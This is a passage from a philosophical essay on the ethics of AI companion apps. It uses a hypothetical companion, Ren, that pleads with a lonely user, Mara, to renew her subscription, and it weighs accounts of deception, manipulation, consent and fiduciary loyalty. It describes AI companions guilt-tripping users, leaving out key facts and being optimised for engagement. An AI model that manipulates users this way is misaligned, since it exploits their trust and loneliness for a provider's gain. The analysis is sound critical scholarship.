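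Defenders of the view can reply with another case from the same paper, in which Melanie helps her victim and speaks to him cooperatively as part of a plan to steal his money later. Each helpful act, taken alone, gives him some reason to trust her, but it is also a step in deceiving him. A provider would be in Melanie's position if it had Ren be kind for months so that the renewal pitch would succeed, even if Ren never said anything false. It would not be, or at least not so clearly, if it made Ren kind because people like kindness.

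They argue that honesty applies only to things it is appropriate to treat as persons, since people trust persons but only rely on tools. If Ren is only a tool, it can be neither honest nor dishonest, and any dishonesty belongs to the people at the company. This is consistent with the argument from false friendship, which was always directed against whoever profits.

They add that honesty depends on the speaker's role. A lawyer who keeps quiet in court about the weak points in her client's case is doing her job, but a friend who kept quiet in the same way might be dishonest. An AI system's role is still unsettled, because people use the same system as a friend, a therapist and a legal adviser. When Ren discusses the renewal, it speaks as both Mara's friend and the company's sales channel, and she can't tell which standard to hold it to.

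### Who does the wrong

Sparrow's version of the argument applies even if no one profits. He thinks an owner who deludes himself breaches only a weak duty to see the world accurately. He places the serious fault with designers who intend people to form attachments based on false beliefs, and it may extend to those who merely foresee it. He compares robot companions to a machine that convinces bedridden grandparents they are going to dances and skiing. He says few people would find that acceptable, even if the grandparents learned the truth and chose to stay connected. He may overestimate how many people would agree, particularly if the person connected had no better option.

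Profit does make the wrong easier to see. Donath's *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* (2018) begins with an investment company's advertisement showing a boy beside a lake with a shiny metal dog. Some viewers found it heartwarming, while others saw a "weapon-like creature". A friendly manner makes people less likely to ask whom a robot serves, which is the question in Donath's title. Sony designed its robot dog AIBO to seem sentient, and owners grew attached to theirs before Sony ended the line. The dog behaved loyally, but it had depended on Sony's product plans from the start. Arnet adds that a company selling relief from loneliness depends on lonely people for its customers.

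Elder treats deception about friendship as a moral drawback but doesn't give an overall verdict. She says there is nothing wrong with Monopoly money, but it would be bad to let confused patients believe they were being paid with it, even if they never tried to spend it. Still, if a care home's only alternative is to leave residents isolated and lonely, deceiving them may be the best choice available. It is much easier to argue that simulated friendship always counts against an influence than that it always makes the influence wrong.

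### Fiction, and friends by treatment

An obvious reply is that fiction doesn't deceive people who know it is fiction. In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno rejects Sparrow's charge of sentimentality by drawing on work about how people can feel for characters they know are invented. If a reader isn't foolish to grieve for a heroine, Mara isn't foolish to enjoy hearing about Ren's afternoon.

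The honesty account lends this some support. A bluff in poker is a dishonest assertion but an honest move in the game, because the rules allow it. The same sentence can also be honest towards one listener and dishonest towards another. In one of Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' examples, a climber tells two friends to meet at 16:15. One understands that he means 16:30, and the other, who is always late, does not. Ren's story could likewise be honest towards a user who is playing along and dishonest towards one who isn't.

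But the fiction covers only what happens inside the story. Unlike the reader of a novel, Mara is being asked to renew a subscription so that she and her companion can stay together. She would pay with real money, so she needs to know who is asking for it.

On relational accounts, the argument fails at an earlier point, because a thing's social standing depends on how people treat it, and what it has inside matters less or not at all. *Social Robots and Society*, a textbook chapter, reports that some researchers think it a mistake to treat robots as if they had human qualities, while others think it can be useful or fitting. John Danaher's defence of robot friendship is similar in spirit to relational accounts, since it gives most weight to how the robot behaves.

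A relationalist could even use the comparison with money to defend Ren. A banknote has no inner quality that gives it value, and it works because people accept it. By the same reasoning, if enough people accept Ren as a friend, Ren is not a forgery. One answer is that money is only a means, so a forgery that everyone accepted would work as money, whereas people want friendship for its own sake. Turkle's answer is that a relationship depends on what the robot feels as well as on what the human feels. A relationalist will reject that, but the defense also faces a difficulty on relational grounds. Mara treats Ren as a friend, while the provider treats it as a product. If treatment decides Ren's standing, Ren is at best partly a friend, and the provider's treatment is what matters for the renewal.

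### Mara's renewal, and a companion that sells nothing

On this view, Ren would plainly be wrong to say that it looks forward to telling Mara about its day and would hate for the two of them to stop. Ren felt no such anticipation, and the reply appeals to the loyalty Mara would owe a friend while the company collects the fee. An even-handed account of the subscription would be far better, though a strict defender of the view would want the company to give it in its own name because, coming from Ren, it would still rely on trust that Ren hasn't earned. The same defender would have to object to Ren's advice to "go to sleep and decide tomorrow" if Mara listens only because she thinks Ren cares. That seems too strict, since the advice is good and Mara could check it for herself. The strongest objection to it is that it carries Elder's moral cost.

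The objection applies even without a commercial aim. If a charity ran Ren for free, it would resemble Elder's actors, who exploit no one, but on this view the pretence would still count against it. The charity would have a better chance of showing that the benefits justified the pretence. If Mara had written Ren herself, nobody else would have deceived her. Aristotle thought that a man who deceives himself about a friend "must blame himself", and on Sparrow's account she would have breached a weak duty at most.

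The objection applies only to companions that imitate a friend. O'Hara (2010), in *Arius in Cyberspace*, defines a companion as an agent that knows a great deal about one person and takes its purpose from that person's intentions. He sees no reason for it to resemble a human, just as a trowel would be worse if it were made to resemble a hand. Such a companion could remind Mara of her bedtime and tell her how often she had used the app. She might talk to it less than she talks to Ren, but the walking study suggests that it could still be as useful.

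## The view that the wrong lies in manipulation

A user can enjoy Ren's company, know that it is software, have no complaint about the simulated friendship, and still object to one particular message. People who think the wrong lies in manipulation accept that companionship may be innocent, and they judge each message by how it influences the user. They can therefore say that Ren is wrong to plead for the renewal but right to tell Mara to go to sleep. This gives them an advantage over people who object to the friendship itself, who have trouble explaining what would be wrong with telling her to sleep.

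It is hard to say which ways of influencing someone are faulty, and philosophers disagree. The answer has some legal weight now that the EU bans certain manipulative techniques.

### Between giving reasons and leaving no choice

Philosophers usually place manipulation between two clearer kinds of influence. In *rational persuasion*, one person gives another reasons to weigh for herself, as Ren would if it told Mara what the subscription costs and what she would lose without it. In *coercion*, one person leaves another no acceptable alternative. An app can hardly do that over a monthly fee. Even if the provider threatened to delete everything Ren remembers about her, Mara could probably still refuse, so the threat would put pressure on her without coercing her.

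Much influence falls in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs the drug but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Ren's plea works in much the same way, since Mara would renew to keep Ren happy.

But some harmless influences are also neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may tell smokers nothing new, and dressing up for a date is poor evidence of what someone is like on an ordinary day, yet few people would call either manipulation. So it isn't enough to define manipulation as any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* makes this point about a mental-health assistant that plays on social stereotypes. We can't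 tell much about whether the assistant does anything wrong just from knowing that it neither persuades rationally nor coerces.

A provider is responsible for the influence it chooses to have on Mara, even though Ren can't avoid influencing her. The provider might object that any phrasing of Ren's answer will tilt Mara's decision. Surgeons have the same problem. They can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear about survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds to this kind of objection with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other but still aren't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

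### Three definitions

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, say that online manipulation is the use of digital tools to covertly steer a person's choices by finding and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. An influence is covert if its target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. If the target sees through it, the manipulation was only attempted. They think such influence can cost people money but does more serious harm to their autonomy, their ability to govern their own choices.

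In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone operating a machine with three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has a proper setting. A person's beliefs should be true, and she should attend to those relevant to the matter at hand. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should fit the situation and draw her attention to things in proportion to their importance. To manipulate someone is to try to move any of these levers away from its proper setting.

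For this purpose, the proper setting is whatever the manipulator thinks it is. Noggle models this on lying, since someone who says something he believes is false has lied even if the statement turns out to be true. So a racist who tries to stir up racial fear that he believes is warranted isn't manipulating anyone, though Noggle adds that what he does might be worse than manipulation.

Noggle gives an example close to Ren's plea. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. She already knew what he wanted, so he hasn't deceived her. He is trying to get her to give his preference more weight than he knows it should have.

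Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, looks instead at how the influencer picks a method. On his definition, someone acts manipulatively if and only if

1. he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
2. he disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The second condition concerns the method, so an influencer who believes that the other person has good reasons may still be manipulating them. A car salesman may be convinced that a car suits the buyer, but he manipulates her if he would have used the same sales pitch whether or not it showed her why the car suits her. Klenk originally called this careless influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he calls it indifference, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. He uses "manipulation" as a neutral word. Parents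 often influence small children without caring whether the children see the reasons, and he suspects that this is often permissible.

### Three lines from Ren

Suppose Ren might send Mara any of three messages that night. One is an open plea, "Please don't go, I'd hate it if we stopped talking." Another is a remark that the yearly plan costs a third less per month than she pays now. This is true, but Ren leaves out that the free version covers nearly everything she uses. The last is a warm reminder that she has an early start and should get some sleep. Here is roughly how the three definitions apply:

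| | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open plea | Not manipulative, unless the provider hides how it chose or aimed the line | Manipulative, if the people behind it think Mara's guilt is out of place | Manipulative, if they chose it only because it brings renewals |
| Selective remark | Manipulative, if Mara couldn't easily notice what is missing | Manipulative, if they think the free version is relevant | Unclear, because the remark does give her a reason to renew |
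| Sleep reminder | Not manipulative, unless it serves a hidden aim | Not manipulative | Manipulative, if they chose it only because it keeps customers |

The accounts differ most over the plea. Mara can see what Ren is trying to get and how, so nothing in the plea itself is hidden. The provider may still be targeting her covertly, for example by testing dozens of farewells on other users (researchers have measured such tactics in real companion apps) and sending this one on evenings when she sounds lonely.

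On Noggle's account, manipulation need not involve anything hidden. The company's staff presumably believe that Ren won't suffer if Mara leaves. If they have Ren plead anyway, they are trying to make Mara feel guilt that they think is out of place. They have less excuse than Hansel, who did want Chinese food. Oddly, an employee who sincerely believed that Ren would miss Mara wouldn't be manipulating her by writing the same words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle has since revised his account and now defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which can include giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. This would cover Mara if she had decided to let the subscription lapse but renewed because she couldn't bear to say no.

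**The selective remark** resembles Noggle's example of a charity appeal that doesn't mention how much of the money goes to salaries and other overheads. On Noggle's account, leaving out a fact that one considers relevant is manipulation because it is an attempt to stop the other person from attending to that fact. The remark is probably also manipulation on the hidden-influence account, although that depends on how easily Mara could look up what the free version includes.

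Klenk's definition handles the remark less well. The lower price is a real reason to take the yearly plan, and his definition covers only reasons *for* doing what the influencer wants. A provider could choose the remark because it reveals such a reason, keep quiet about her reasons against renewing, and apparently not count as manipulating her. Klenk could answer that a provider this selective would have used any line that sold subscriptions. That is probably true of many providers, but it is a guess about their motives, and the definition still seems to have a gap.

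On Noggle's account, the reminder isn't manipulative, because it moves Mara in what the speaker takes to be the right direction. Noggle calls this kind of influence "non-rational counselling". His example is someone who describes starving children vividly so that the listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves. He therefore rejects the idea that certain techniques, such as appeals to emotion, are manipulative in themselves. On Klenk's account, the same reminder could be manipulative, though not necessarily wrong, if the provider sends it because rested customers cancel less often and would send it whether or not it showed Mara any reason to sleep.

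Manipulation may be regrettable even when it helps someone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. It seems plausible that he did the right thing on balance, but also that it would have been better to find another way. Much the same would be true if Ren got Mara to bed by exaggerating the dangers of a late night, when Ren could easily just tell her the time.

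### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Klenk's main objection to the hidden-influence account is that some manipulation is done openly. He borrows an example in which a father, Mike, doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Even if she knew exactly what he was doing, it would still seem manipulative.

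Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to be hidden, a salesman's flattery stops being manipulation as soon as the buyer sees through it. He worries that this view would lead policymakers to educate the public when they should be restraining sellers. On this account, the provider of a companion could use the same line on two users and manipulate only the one who didn't notice. Some users in the Elon survey thought their bot wanted to keep them talking, and it would be strange if noticing this were enough to clear the provider.

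Defenders of the account can reply that noticing does make a difference. If Mara knows that Ren is trying to make her feel guilty, she can take that into account, and her decision is her own. She may decide badly, but people often act on bad reasons without having been manipulated. This reply has some merit, but knowing how an influence works doesn't always weaken it. In another of Klenk's examples, a woman who works in online marketing knows exactly why she sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She hadn't planned to have children, but she begins to have doubts anyway. Similarly, the builders who set their own agents' timers were still moved by the resulting messages, although nobody was trying to sell them anything.

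One could also weaken the account so that trying to hide the influence is enough for manipulation. The salesman would then be manipulating even a buyer who saw through him, but Mike still wouldn't be manipulating Janice, since he hid nothing. Hidden influence therefore seems too narrow as a definition. It does cover any testing and targeting that happened before a companion's message reached the user, which she can't guard against even if she is alert.

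### When nobody meant it

Suppose no one at the company wrote the plea. Engineers set up a system that tries many replies and keeps those that tend to precede a renewal, and after a few weeks Ren began to plead. No employee intended to make Mara feel guilty, and neither did the software, at least not in the way a person would.

Real systems come close to this. *Artificial Influence* (2023) describes Xiaoice, a chatbot that began at Microsoft. Its makers optimised it for the number of turns in a conversation, and by the company's own figures it averaged 23 per session, compared with nine in text conversations between people. Software can also persuade people of things its makers would rather they didn't believe. LaMDA, a Google language model, convinced one of the company's engineers that it was sentient.

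Noggle's 1996 definition of manipulation requires an intention to lead someone astray, so on that definition nobody has manipulated Mara. He had a sensible reason for the requirement, since it makes little sense to forbid people to manipulate if they can't tell when they are doing it. But the requirement would let a company escape the charge of manipulation by leaving the writing to an optimiser.

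The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several answers to the question of whether a system without intentions can manipulate people. One could say that manipulation never requires intention, or that it always does and the system therefore isn't manipulating anyone, but many people will find both answers unappealing. Some philosophers say that technology manipulates only in a looser sense. Klenk asks whether concern for the user's reasons plays any part in the influence, and it plays none when a system selects replies purely for their effect on renewals.

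Klenk goes further and asks whether machines can aim to reveal reasons at all, since he thinks most AI systems couldn't even comprehend causes. This is much harder to say of current models, which can explain why someone with an early start should go to bed. And if machines can't aim to reveal reasons, then everything Ren says is manipulative, including an even-handed account of the subscription, so calling an answer manipulative wouldn't help decide which answer Ren should give.

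The more promising answer is to look at the people who built the system. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that intending to get one's way and being reckless about how one does it is enough for manipulation, even if one is unaware of the intention. Engineers who tell a system to raise renewals and never check what it has learned seem to fit that description. A company also can't stay ignorant for long. Once an employee has read the transcripts, seen that Ren is playing on people's guilt, and left the pleas in place, that employee has chosen to keep them. Noggle's definition then comes close to applying too, with the provider as the manipulator and Ren as its instrument.

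A 1999 set of principles for persuasive technology held designers responsible for every outcome they could reasonably predict, on the grounds that a computer has no intentions of its own. It ended with a golden rule that designers should never try to persuade people of anything they themselves wouldn't consent to be persuaded of. The rule is useful here because a team can apply it before release, without settling what the software intends.

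But the rule covers only what people are persuaded of, and the trouble with Ren's plea is its method. A product manager might be willing to be persuaded to renew a subscription, but not by a friend begging her at midnight, so the rule needs to cover methods too. She may also have a full social life and find the plea merely silly. The 1999 principles drew support from John Rawls, who proposed that people choose rules without knowing who in society they will turn out to be. By that test, the manager would have to ask whether she would consent to the plea if she might turn out to be one of the app's loneliest users.

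### Charm, advertising and friends

An obvious objection is that these definitions cover far too much. People flatter each other, dress up, and wait for a good moment to ask for a favour, usually without asking themselves whether they are revealing reasons. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is pervasive and often benign, and that courtship may require some of it. For Shlomo Cohen, manipulation includes soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a social occasion go better. He concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. Robert Arrington thinks that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips, after reviewing a large body of evidence, concludes that its critics greatly overestimate its power.

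Klenk accepts that a great many sales are manipulative on his definition, but replies that they needn't be wrong. This is consistent, but it means that calling Ren's plea manipulative isn't yet a criticism, and Klenk needs a separate theory of when manipulation is wrong. Baron offers part of such a theory. She thinks there is a presumption against manipulation, which some settings cancel altogether, such as a feint in sport or a play meant to make its audience cry. In other settings the presumption stands, but a good enough reason can outweigh it.

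Noggle's definition is narrower to begin with. Charming someone is manipulative only if the charmer is trying to produce a belief, desire or feeling that he himself thinks is out of place. An advertiser who sincerely believes in the product isn't manipulating anyone, though Noggle doubts there are many such advertisers. An advertisement suggesting that a car will make its owner young and sexy does count as manipulative, which seems right.

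For companions, the best reply is probably that different relationships have different terms. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship. Noggle thinks that genuine friendship requires giving up manipulation. Shoppers expect sales talk from a car dealer and allow for it, but they don't expect it from a friend. *Artificial Influence* describes a user who asks a virtual romantic partner what to have for dinner and gets the name of a restaurant that pays for the mention, a recommendation that would be unremarkable on a billboard.

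This reply creates a difficulty for people who hold this view, since they began by calling the companionship innocent and now rely on it to explain why Ren's plea is worse than an advertisement. They can still say that being a companion wrongs nobody but raises the standard for any selling the companion does. A discount notice under the company's own name would then be ordinary advertising, even if the company chose the wording for its effect on sales. But the company would wrong Mara by having Ren plead with her, because it has invited her to treat Ren as a friend.

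## The view that companion influence is acceptable when it helps and is freely accepted

Mara may not feel wronged. She pays for Ren, knows a company runs it, and sleeps better when it tells her to go to bed. Some people think this mostly settles the matter, because they believe a companion may influence its user if the influence does her good and she has freely agreed to it, whether or not the machine cares about her.

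There is a lot to be said for this. Adults may choose their own company, including company that their friends think is a waste of time. People also accept care from those who are paid to give it. A patient can be grateful to a kind nurse while knowing perfectly well that she wouldn't come without her wages. And sometimes influence is what the customer came for. Someone who hires a running coach wants to be talked out of bed, and if Mara wants earlier nights, a companion that never tried to change her mind would be a poor purchase. (Many objections to regulating companions start from here too.)

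At least one maker describes its product in similar terms. Dor Skuler runs Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, a talking robot for older people. In AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, he says that machines must offer lonely older people "not just utility but real companionship". He also called ElliQ "a goal-oriented machine" in an interview with Fortune (2023), and its goals include hydration, medication and nutrition. In *The Results Are In* (2023), the company gives its mission as "reducing loneliness and empowering independence". Although a mission statement is partly advertising, a buyer can know about and share these goals, and few owners would feel betrayed if ElliQ suggested that they drink some water.

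### Friends who fall short of the ideal

John Danaher wrote the best-known philosophical defence of this view. In an essay for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he distinguishes three kinds of friendship. People value a utility friendship for what they get out of it and a pleasure friendship because they enjoy it. An Aristotelian friendship, the kind Aristotle prized most, rests on shared values and makes both friends better people. It seems to require honesty and equality, which critics say a robot can't offer.

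Danaher cautiously answers that a friendship can fall short of this ideal and still be worth having. His tennis partner could be lying about his job and family, and the tennis would be just as enjoyable. Ren's invented afternoon might be harmless in the same way. Danaher adds that people need to keep the kinds of friendship separate in their minds. This condition matters more than he suggests, because the tennis partner's lies would no longer be harmless if he asked for a loan.

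Danaher's bolder answer, which he also defends in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), is that robots could meet the Aristotelian ideal of friendship. *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* defends the more modest claim that people can have some degree of friendship with robots now. Nobody can look into a friend's mind, and according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, Danaher thinks that "certain consistent performances" are enough between humans, so it would be arbitrary to ask more of a robot. Danaher also considers a robot that acts for its manufacturer's benefit at the expense of the friendship, and asks how this differs from the betrayals that are common among humans.

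I don't think this reply gives a provider much comfort, because it admits that such conduct would be a betrayal.

 

Ren also differs from a human friend in that someone at the provider can read its system prompt and find out what its training rewarded. If the provider keeps this information to itself, it can't fairly tell Mara to judge Ren by its performance on the grounds that nobody has anything else to go on.

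### Whether companions help

The founding experiment on such agents is the month-long trial of Laura, the on-screen exercise adviser. Bickmore and Picard (2005), in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, randomly assigned 101 people to three groups. One group had short daily conversations with a sociable version of Laura that joked and referred back to earlier sessions. The second talked to a version that kept to the task, and the third had no agent. All three groups got progress charts and the same kind of educational material.

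People liked the sociable Laura more than the task-only version (5.2 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale), felt a stronger bond of liking and trust with her, and were more eager to continue. At the last session, 69% of the sociable group chose "Take care Laura, I'll miss you" over "Bye", compared with 35% of the task-only group. Three participants pleaded with the experimenters to leave the system running.

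They did not exercise more, though. Activity rose in all three groups during the month, with no significant differences between them, and fell once the programme ended. Bickmore and Picard then looked only at the 45 or so least active people. In the final week, those with either version of Laura reached thirty minutes of activity on 5.7 days, against 3.4 for those with no agent. So an adviser may have helped people who needed one, but there is no sign that her friendliness did, though the trial may have been too small to detect it. One participant didn't know whether Laura cared, but said "it worked for me and I'm happy." That remark sums up the view, although the task-only Laura might have worked just as well.

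Most people want a companion for company, so loneliness may be a fairer test of friendliness than exercise. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and colleagues report that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube. In a further experiment, about 310 people completed a week of talking to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day, while about 360 others only reported how lonely they felt. On a 100-point scale, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. Loneliness also declined over the week in the group without a chatbot, so the experiment gives good evidence of relief after each chat but not of lasting change. The published abstract accordingly describes "momentary reductions".

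Longer tests are less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot improved students' mood, but only those who texted a person became less lonely. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that the student pairs had briefly met in person, which slightly favoured the humans. Few of the students were very lonely to begin with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people, which found that using a companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships compared with playing word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than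 the companion, which counts against the view that companions are inherently addictive.

There are favourable results too. In a study reported by PsyPost, loneliness fell more among students who used Replika than among students given standard support activities. Older and more isolated people might gain more than undergraduates. A New York pilot with nearly 1,000 older adults reported a decline in loneliness, according to Fortune (2026). But when *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials with a total of 190 people, the plausible effects ranged from a very large benefit to a large harm. Elizabeth Broadbent, who surveyed ElliQ's users, told The Robot Report that most respondents felt less lonely and that the next step should be a randomised trial.

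A companion can probably make someone less lonely for an evening, which is a real benefit, but it is much less certain to make them less lonely in the long run. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less human contact, although people whose lives are getting worse may also turn to companions more. Mara hopes to have more human friends, so she has reason to care about the long-term effect as well as the immediate relief.

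### What free acceptance requires

The view requires more than benefit, because a company could help Mara in ways she never agreed to. It also requires that she give informed consent and be free to leave.

To be informed, Mara has to know whom Ren serves and what it has instructions to promote. Hornsby distinguishes users who believe that a robot is their friend, whom she calls delusional, from users who only imagine it as part of a game. Someone playing the game seems able to consent to it, but Mara's subscription isn't part of the game, because she pays for it with real money. De Freitas and colleagues found that people underestimated how much a companion would relieve their loneliness, so some of those who refuse one may be badly informed too.

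Freedom to leave requires more than a cancel button. Some of the young adults in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had ended their relationships with AI partners, so leaving is possible, but the subtitle refers to companions "that Won't Let Their Users Go". If Mara cancels, she loses a listener who knows her colleagues' names, and the company keeps the records that gave Ren this knowledge. The company could make leaving easier by letting her take the records with her, but it makes leaving harder if it has Ren plead with her to stay.

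### Agreeing because of the bond

Consent is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose that in the third month Ren asks whether it may message Mara at work when she seems low, and she says yes. She would have said no on the first day, and the main change since then is that she has grown fond of Ren.

This can't void her consent by itself, or nobody could consent to anything a friend proposed. People let old friends influence them more than strangers, often rightly, because they know what those friends are like. But the provider is more like a therapist than a friend. Professional rules forbid therapists to start a romance with a patient, even a willing one, because the treatment itself may have produced the willingness. A provider also produces the bond as part of its service, and it can choose to make its request when the bond is strongest.

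*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then were randomly assigned one of the two for five minutes. They rated the AI above the human only if they had asked for the AI. Yet another language model rated the AI's replies as about equally empathetic whether or not people had asked for it. Choice itself seems to make this kind of support better, which favours a view that relies on choice.

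Talking to the AI also made people more likely to want an AI the next time. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI wanted one again, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. The shift appeared even among people who had originally asked for a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

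Five minutes is hardly long enough to form a bond, so the short experiments probably show people learning that the AI was more supportive than they had expected. Similarly, people who had wanted an AI but got a human became more willing to choose a human. Learning from experience isn't sinister, but whoever decides what people try first has some influence over what they later prefer. A provider that offers a month of free, intimate conversation before it mentions a price is influencing whether users will agree to pay.

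Bickmore and Picard's trial measured users' bond with the agent separately from their agreement about goals and tasks, and the sociable Laura strengthened only the bond. People can evidently grow closer to an agent without agreeing any more with what it is trying to get them to do. So Mara's affection for Ren is no evidence that she has accepted a new goal on its list. The company has to ask her, preferably in its own name and when she isn't confiding in Ren.

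A break might also help. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had gone without AI assistants for two weeks reported a greater sense of autonomy than the control group two weeks after the break ended. Most of them used AI for work, so this only hints at how a break from companions would affect people.

### Consent in advance

A natural reply is that Mara can consent before any bond forms. On the first day, she tells Ren to send her to bed at eleven. When Ren does so three months later, it is carrying out a decision she made with a clear head, as the sailors did when they kept Ulysses tied to the mast.

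This works well for bedtimes because the instruction is specific and serves Mara's own goal. It is harder to apply when she says "not tonight" at eleven. Ulysses told his crew to ignore his later orders because he expected the Sirens to rob him of his judgement, whereas Mara is only enjoying herself, or perhaps has had bad news and needs to talk. Ren should remind her and then accept her answer, unless she explicitly asked it to be stricter.

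First-day consent also has a weakness, because Mara doesn't yet know what living with a companion is like. Three months later she knows, but by then she is attached to Ren. Since neither moment is ideal, there is reason to ask her more than once.

What people accept seems to depend a good deal on whether the agent suggests or acts. Vythilingam, Richards and Formosa (2022), in *The Ethical Acceptability of Artificial Social Agents*, had 199 students, mostly first-year psychology students, talk to an animated study guide and rate what it did from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

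| What the agent does | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Suggests that the student help a struggling classmate | 4.80 |
| Shares the student's anonymised data to help others | 4.49 |
| Warns that an assignment resembles other work | 4.34 |
| Invites the student to share emotions and private thoughts | 4.12 |
| Pretends to remember its own experiences of studying | 3.92 |
| Asks whether the student has ever copied someone's work | 3.84 |
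| Signs the student up for a study group automatically | 2.67 |

Most of the ratings are close to neutral. The exception is the automatic sign-up, even though the agent chose the group to fit the student's stated preferences. Telling an agent what one likes is evidently not the same as authorising it to act. By the same reasoning, "send me to bed at eleven" doesn't permit Ren to lock the app or guilt her into going to bed. The students didn't rate any sales attempts, so the study doesn't show how they would feel about the renewal.

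Advance consent is also easy to abuse. Mara could give it by accepting terms of service that say the companion "may encourage continued use", but would probably never read that line. Mara's most useful instruction on the first day might be "never talk to me about renewing", but like any other refusal, it would bind Ren only if code enforced it.

On this view, the best thing Ren can do on the night of the renewal is tell her to sleep and decide tomorrow, because she has asked for that kind of influence. An even-handed account of the subscription is also acceptable, since she asked the question. The plea is not acceptable, because it does her no evident good, she never agreed to it, and it makes leaving harder. The case would be closer if she had chosen a clingy personality for Ren from a menu, as some users might for fun. She would then have little reason to complain if Ren acted reluctant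 to say goodnight, but she still wouldn't have agreed to clingy behavior when she was deciding whether to renew.

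## The view that the agent owes its loyalty to the user

Suppose Ren gives Mara an even-handed account of the subscription, and she renews and never regrets it. Nobody has pleaded with her or hidden anything important. Some people would still object that the company that collects the fee also decides how Ren answers questions about it, and can change those answers at any time. They think an agent should work for the people who rely on its advice, and that its divided loyalty is itself the wrong.

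Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, compares the company to a trustee who invests trust money in a venture she personally profits from. She has breached her duty even if the venture does well. The person whose money it is usually can't tell a sound decision from a self-serving one, just as Mara can't see why Ren says what it says. The legal test is therefore whether the trustee had a reason to favour herself.

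### Why the law demands loyalty

Most sellers owe their customers honesty and not much more, but doctors, lawyers and trustees have a fiduciary duty to put the other person's interests first. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) imagines a doctor without this duty, who could talk patients into expensive treatments that did them no good. Patients lack the expertise to object, are in no state to shop around, and have trusted the doctor with their bodies and their secrets.

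Power over someone else's interests isn't enough to create the duty, since employers have plenty of power over their employees without being their fiduciaries. On Lange's account, the difference is an *undertaking*, in which one party leads the other to believe, through words or behavior, that it will look after her interests, and she has good reason to rely on this. A companion repeatedly gives such an undertaking through its attentive and concerned manner, and Lange argues that the undertaking binds the company even if the terms of service deny it.

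The view that the agent owes its loyalty to the user is best read as a moral claim for now. According to Erickson, fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) doubt that American courts would extend it without new legislation, because users lack the direct control over these systems that the law requires a principal to have.

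Lange divides the duty into four:

| Duty | What it requires | On the night of the renewal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty | Not putting one's own interests, or a third party's, ahead of the user's | What Ren says doesn't depend on what the renewal is worth to the company |
| Care | Competent judgement, and finding out what one needs to know | The company has checked whether months of use do people like Mara any harm |
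| Candour | Disclosing what the user needs to know to protect herself | Ren mentions the free version and any big change planned for next month |
| Good faith | Using one's authority only for purposes that fit the relationship | The company hasn't rebuilt Ren around its own idea of how Mara should live |

Erickson adds confidentiality. If Mara has told Ren that Sundays are lonely, the company may not use this to send its offers on Sundays.

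### From personal data to human-like design

The idea of applying fiduciary duties to technology companies began with personal data. Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, pointed out that a trustee looks after someone's property, whereas a doctor or lawyer also looks after sensitive information. He called fiduciaries who handle such information *information fiduciaries* and proposed that some online companies should count as them too. Without that status, a company is legally a stranger to its users and may use what it learns about them against them unless a contract forbids it.

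Balkin's aim was partly constitutional. An American law that restricts what companies do with information may conflict with the right to free speech, but a doctor who reveals a patient's secrets generally can't appeal to that right. Balkin developed this argument in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015). He and Zittrain add that online companies, like the older fiduciaries, have become almost indispensable, hold information that could hurt people, and can watch their customers much more closely than their customers can watch them.

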